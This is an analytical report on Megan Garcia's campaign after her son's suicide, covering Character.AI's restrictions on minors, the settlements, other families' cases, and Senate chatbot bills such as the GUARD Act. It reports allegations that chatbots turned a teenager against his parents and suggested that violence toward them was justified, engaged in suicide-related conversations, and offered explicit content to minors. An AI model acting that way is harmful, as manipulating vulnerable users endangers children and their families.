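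Her two requests also conflict. An age check that reads a teenager's conversations needs more of the data she is worried about, while one that relies on identity documents collects other sensitive information. Garcia seems to have recognised the problem, since she asked Congress for "privacy preserving" methods, but she did not say which ones would qualify.

The restriction took effect in late November. The company launched a feature that week for minors to "create and explore fiction", according to KALW's *Menlo Park AI company limits chatbot access to minors following lawsuits* (2025). Garcia still said the policy had come "too late". The Kentucky Attorney General has since alleged that this feature, Stories, lets under-18s create explicit and romantic scenarios between chatbots. If that is true, the company has removed the one-to-one relationship that Garcia considered most dangerous but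 has not kept such content away from children.

### The risk of sudden withdrawal

Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned that carrying it out could endanger some teenagers. Those who lost a chatbot "might feel like their best friend just died", she said in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. She added that researchers had linked at least some suicidal behaviour to abrupt losses of this kind. She asked California's public health department to tell parents to watch their children closely in the weeks after 25 November. The department did not tell KQED whether it would.

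Jain had raised the same concern on the day of the announcement. The company answered that it was moving slowly. It had consulted experts in teen online safety, cut daily hours in advance, publicised the change widely and given users lists of mental health resources and other forums for teenagers. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought the time limits were better than going "cold turkey", but he wanted a more gradual reduction, help reaching real clinicians, and guidance for parents on recognising dependence.

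The process took 27 days. Garcia had cited reporting that users, including adults, averaged more than two hours a day on the platform. If teenagers' use was similar, the first cap would barely have affected a typical teenage user, and most of the reduction would have had to fit into the remaining weeks. Halpern did not estimate how many were at risk, but anyone who accepts Garcia's account of how strongly children become attached has reason to take the warning seriously. It is an argument for a slower exit with more support, and neither Halpern nor Torney used it to argue for keeping minors on the chatbots.

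### The settlement and the joint statement

A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other families' cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the filings described a settlement "in principle" and contained no admission of liability. Neither side disclosed the terms, and the families' lawyers and Character.AI at first declined to comment.

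In October, Garcia had said that her case was in discovery, when each side must hand over documents, and that she expected "a long road ahead". The Georgia senator Ed Setzler had urged her not to settle because he wanted a trial, where those documents might become public. The settlement ended that prospect. News reports of the agreement did not mention whether it gave her access to her son's last messages.

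Nearly a week later, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center said in a joint statement that the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens" and would press the rest of the industry to adopt similar standards (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

The statement's tone is much closer to Bergman's than to Garcia's. Ten weeks earlier, Garcia had called the age verification plan meaningless without more detail and questioned the company's motives. Bergman, whose firm co-signed the statement, had praised the company in similar terms in October. The passages Duffy quoted contain no words from Garcia, so they are poor evidence that she had changed her mind about the product. The two sides also said the families would continue their "education and advocacy efforts".

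## The parents' campaign and the push for a federal law

Courthouse News described Garcia as the first person in the United States to sue an AI company for wrongful death. Two Texas families sued Character.AI that December, and one of the mothers testified as Jane Doe alongside Garcia at the September 2025 Senate hearing. She said learning about Garcia "gave me the courage to start my own fight", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. She had stayed anonymous to protect her family, but Garcia called her "Mandy" at the hearing, and by November the mother was giving interviews as Mandi Furniss.

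### The other families

Furniss and her husband Josh say their autistic son was a cheerful teenager until 2023, when he began using Character.AI. They said in *AI chatbot dangers* (2025), from ABC's Good Morning America, that he then withdrew from the family, harmed himself and threatened his parents. They allege that the chatbots turned him against his parents and suggested that violence towards them was justified. Character.AI declined to comment on the litigation. Furniss told the Senate that she had limited his screen time, used parental controls and kept him off social media. Her account suggests that attentive parents cannot always prevent such harm.

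She also raised forced arbitration in the campaign. Character.AI argued that her son, at 15, had accepted a contract that sent disputes to arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100. Senator Hawley called this an offer of $100, and she agreed, but her prepared remarks describe a cap. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), she said the company had been slow to pay the arbitrator's fees and had made her son give a deposition, then questioned him for no more than ten minutes. After ten months, the arbitrator found that the clause did not bind a minor, which left the family where it had started.

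Matthew and Maria Raine of Orange County, California, blame OpenAI's ChatGPT for the death of their son Adam. They had thought the chatbot was a study tool. Matthew Raine told the Senate that OpenAI should guarantee ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. In *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) asked Congress to call OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify, require safety testing and impose "real penalties".

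Cynthia Montoya, who pressed Colorado's lawmakers to protect minors, also blames Character.AI. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that her daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Juliana died in 2023, and Senator Klobuchar told the September hearing that her parents had learned of the chatbot conversations only in 2025.

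### Where the parents differ

All four families want companies held accountable for harm to children, but they disagree about how much an age limit would achieve. When Senator Britt asked for one change, Garcia's answer included keeping under-18s off chatbots. Furniss said she was not against AI but wanted safeguards before release and age ratings that parents could trust. Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said the problem went deeper, because he wouldn't want a 20-year-old to be spoken to as his son had been.

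Raine's point shows a limit of the campaign's main demand. A ban for minors would not protect a vulnerable user who has just turned 18, whereas a safer model would protect users of every age. Raine did not treat the two as alternatives, and he also asked why young people needed AI companionship at all.

He argued that OpenAI could block conversations about suicide because ChatGPT already refuses to discuss some political subjects. Those refusals suggest the company can restrict a topic when it wants to, though recognising a user's decline over months is harder than refusing a question. Garcia acknowledged in her written answers that ending a conversation about suicide abruptly could make a person in crisis feel worse. Her solution was to stop the product from entering those conversations at all.

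### Lawyers, researchers and senators

Two legal groups, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, connect most of the families. Both represented Garcia and Furniss, and the Tech Justice Law Project also helped prepare the Raines' complaint against OpenAI. The groups have also influenced the parents' policy advocacy. Long passages of Garcia's and Furniss's written answers to Senator Booker are identical, including the sentence "I am a parent." The answers are better read as a joint policy programme than as conclusions the two parents reached independently, although lawyers often draft such documents and both women may agree with every word. The groups also have a professional interest in some of what the answers request, such as easier access to the courts.

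Common Sense Media supplies research and lobbying. It worked with Stanford Medicine to test chatbots from accounts posing as teenagers. Robbie Torney told the Senate that when the testers made obvious references to suicide, Meta's chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations. Such tests are useful to the parents because other researchers can repeat them, unlike a family's experience. They show how a product responds to chosen prompts, but they don't measure how often real teenagers have such conversations. The American Psychological Association contributes clinical expertise and complained to the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that present themselves as therapists.

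Senators have supplied much of the campaign's publicity. Hawley displayed enlarged excerpts from the Furniss chats at the hearing, and he and his colleagues later invited parents to help launch their bill.

Garcia is the campaign's best-known witness, and her legal training helps. The Senate listed her as a mother from Orlando, with no organisation. Outside California, her best-documented work is in Washington and Georgia. State senator Steve Padilla mentioned her visits to think tanks around the world, but too vaguely to show what she achieved abroad.

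### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act, on 28 October 2025, six weeks after the hearing. Britt, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy cosponsored it, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Hawley's office. RAINN, which works against sexual violence, also backed the bill.

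Garcia, Furniss and Maria Raine spoke at the launch. Fox News' *Mother says AI chatbot encouraged 14-year-old son to commit suicide* quoted Garcia as saying that an adult who behaved as the chatbot had would be in jail, and that there was no criminal liability for a chatbot's conduct but "there should be". She had made the same comparison in her spoken testimony in September without asking for criminal penalties. Character.AI told Fox that it was reviewing the proposal and would have more to announce in the coming weeks. The next day it announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors, so it had presumably been preparing that decision before the launch.

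The bill would ban companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18. Every chatbot would have to tell users that it is not human and has no professional credentials. The version the committee approved would also make it a crime for a company to "knowingly or recklessly" offer minors chatbots that produce sexually explicit material or push them towards suicide, self-harm or violence, according to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office. The word "recklessly" matters because the hardest part of Garcia's case to prove is her claim that the companies knew what they were doing. Prosecutors could meet the recklessness standard by showing that a company had ignored an obvious risk.

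By December 2025, seven more senators had cosponsored the GUARD Act, including Republicans Tom Cotton and Mike Lee and Democrats Mark Kelly and Peter Welch, Sen. Josh Hawley's office announced in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). In late April 2026, Garcia, the Raines and Furniss wrote to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees, and hundreds of others signed the letter. They said the bill offered "meaningful, tangible protections", unlike proposals that contained only "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support", Axios reported.

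The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April. Garcia most likely attended without testifying, and Sen. Josh Hawley probably read out or summarised the families' accounts. Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* listed her among family members who "testified", but Hawley's office, in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), said parents "watched" the vote. Sen. Katie Britt's office called the session an "executive business meeting" in *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), and Senate committees use such meetings to debate and vote on bills, not to question witnesses. The words Fox attributed to Garcia also closely match her September testimony.

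### The competing bills

The letter did not name the weaker proposals it criticised, but Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz had introduced one, the CHATBOT Act, days earlier. Senator Dick Durbin had described a third approach, the AI LEAD Act, at the September 2025 hearing.

| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead senators | Hawley and Blumenthal | Cruz and Schatz | Durbin |
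| Main measure | No AI companions for under-18s | Family accounts that let parents control children's use | A federal right to sue AI companies for harm |
| Other measures | Age checks, disclosure, criminal penalties | Limits on manipulative features, privacy rules, no targeted advertising to minors | None described at the hearing |
| Garcia's position | Endorsed | Criticised indirectly | No clear public endorsement |

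The parents are suspicious of the CHATBOT Act because OpenAI supports it. Their better argument is that family accounts, like Character.AI's own parental controls, help only parents who know about the product. Torney told the Senate that only 37% of parents know their children use AI. The Furniss family seems to have relied on general device controls rather than an account built into the chatbot, which weakens their case as evidence against the bill.

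The CHATBOT Act also has critics who want less regulation. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to it in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026).

Durbin's bill relies on deterrence and would not stop any child from using a chatbot. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, told the parents that companies would change their conduct once it cost them money. This fits Garcia's view that developers neglect self-harm because they see no legal risk in doing so. The bill could work alongside the GUARD Act, since the sponsors' summaries of that act mention criminal and civil penalties but no private right of action.

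The three bills would have affected the families differently. If its age checks had worked, the GUARD Act would have kept Garcia's and Furniss's sons from using Character.AI's companions. The ban may not have covered Adam Raine. Medill News Service (2026) reported that the bill separates AI companions from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which minors could still use. If so, the Raines would have had to rely on the GUARD Act's criminal provisions or on a right to sue like the one Durbin proposed.

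### Stalled in the Senate

After the vote, Hawley asked the Senate majority leader, John Thune, to bring the GUARD Act to the floor at once and threatened to force the issue. House members introduced a bill of the same name that week. As of early December 2026, the full Senate appears not to have voted on it.

Other children's bills were competing for attention. The House passed an online safety package in June, but a rival Senate measure made its future uncertain, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that the act was one of four bills on addictive design and chatbots that the committee advanced that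 day, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

Senators also kept writing new chatbot bills. In June, John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) described as a comprehensive federal framework. In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed a bill to require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Nearly all senators seem to want some rule for chatbots and children, but none of their many bills has become law.

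Late in the year, the most likely vehicle for federal legislation was the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in November that the Senate's version included a Hawley–Durbin measure to help victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. The article did not mention the GUARD Act, but it did report progress on a different request from the parents. On 16 November, Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance when a minor is harmed online, which Garcia and Furniss had both asked for a year earlier. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told senators that without such a ban a right to sue would be "a right in name only".

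Each of these bills will lapse unless it passes both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the same month Durbin retires.

### Objections to a ban for minors

The most serious practical objection to the GUARD Act concerns its age checks. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that takes no position on bills, told Medill News Service that checking everyone's age usually means collecting biometrics or government identification. Age verification then "becomes a form of identity verification", she said, which could deter people from asking about a medical problem or expressing political dissent. US Senator Alex Padilla of California, who is not the state senator behind SB 243, voted for the bill but wanted to refine the age checks because of their privacy and security risks.

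The bill's supporters reply that children already face age limits offline. At the 2025 hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn compared the bill to limits on alcohol and films. But an online service may store a copy of a customer's ID, while a shop assistant only looks at it and hands it back. The bill's age checks also apply much more widely than its ban, so adults who use a general chatbot would have to prove their age to keep children away from a narrower group of products. Garcia has asked for methods that preserve privacy, and the answer to Huddleston depends on whether companies can provide them for that many users.

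Blumenthal told the hearing that a service offered for profit is not protected expression, but that can't be a general rule, since newspapers and films are also sold for profit. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a better argument, that chatbots differ from social media and AI companies therefore have a weaker speech interest to defend. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein told senators that the problem was the functions that keep children engaged, not the content. These arguments address the companies' rights, but not Huddleston's concern about the rights of adult users who want to remain anonymous.

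Civil liberties and privacy groups also consider the bill's wording too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Sen. Josh Hawley's office describes the banned products as companions that "simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions". A tutoring program that encourages a discouraged pupil might fit that description. Cruz asked for changes immediately after voting for the bill, citing a Texas school that he said had produced extraordinary results with AI. Narrowing the definition would protect such tools, but it would also make it easier for ChatGPT to fall outside the ban, even though one of the campaign's most prominent families blames ChatGPT. The parents have not said publicly how narrow a definition they would accept.

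Aden Hizkias of the Chamber of Progress, which opposes the bill, warned of "an entire generation that's not going to have the skill set" to use AI. This would be a strong objection to banning all chatbots, which is what Garcia asked for in September 2025. It is a weaker objection to the GUARD Act if the act still lets teenagers use general assistants, because they could use those to learn to write, research and program, and few of the skills Hizkias has in mind require a companion chatbot.

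A broader criticism is that Congress shouldn't make law from a handful of terrible cases. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues that every new technology sets off a "legislative reflex" to protect children. Ambrose warns against "moral panic" and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Garcia answers that her son's case was not isolated.

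The parents' stories moved senators. Durbin said that such testimony had made a distant issue feel close to home, and the committee probably would not have voted unanimously without it. Whether senators should rely on such stories depends on the rule they are considering. A few well-documented failures can justify requiring a company to fix a dangerous design, as with a faulty car part. Banning a whole category of product for every minor requires more evidence, because a ban also affects teenagers who use companions without harm, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

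### Preemption

Matthew Raine joined Garcia in opposing preemption at the September 2025 hearing. He said AI was "too dangerous" and had moved too fast for preemption. Torney asked Congress to protect states' power to make their own AI policies.

By 2026 the choice was harder, because senators had begun to offer federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. The parents also had more to lose, since states had kept filling the gap left by Congress, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026), published in June. Four days after California's governor signed Adam's Law, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws. The bill would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Garcia has asked for similar measures, but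 families could lose the right to sue that California's laws give them.

Ambrose makes the industry's usual case for a single standard, which is that a patchwork of state rules would complicate compliance without necessarily protecting children. State lawmakers had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. The argument has some force, because some states have weak, industry-backed laws and a child's protection now depends on where the child lives. The passages of the parents' April 2026 letter that Axios published do not mention preemption, so it is unclear whether the parents would accept a federal duty of care that overrode state laws. They would not have to make that choice if a federal minimum let states pass stricter laws, but companies would still face different rules in different states.
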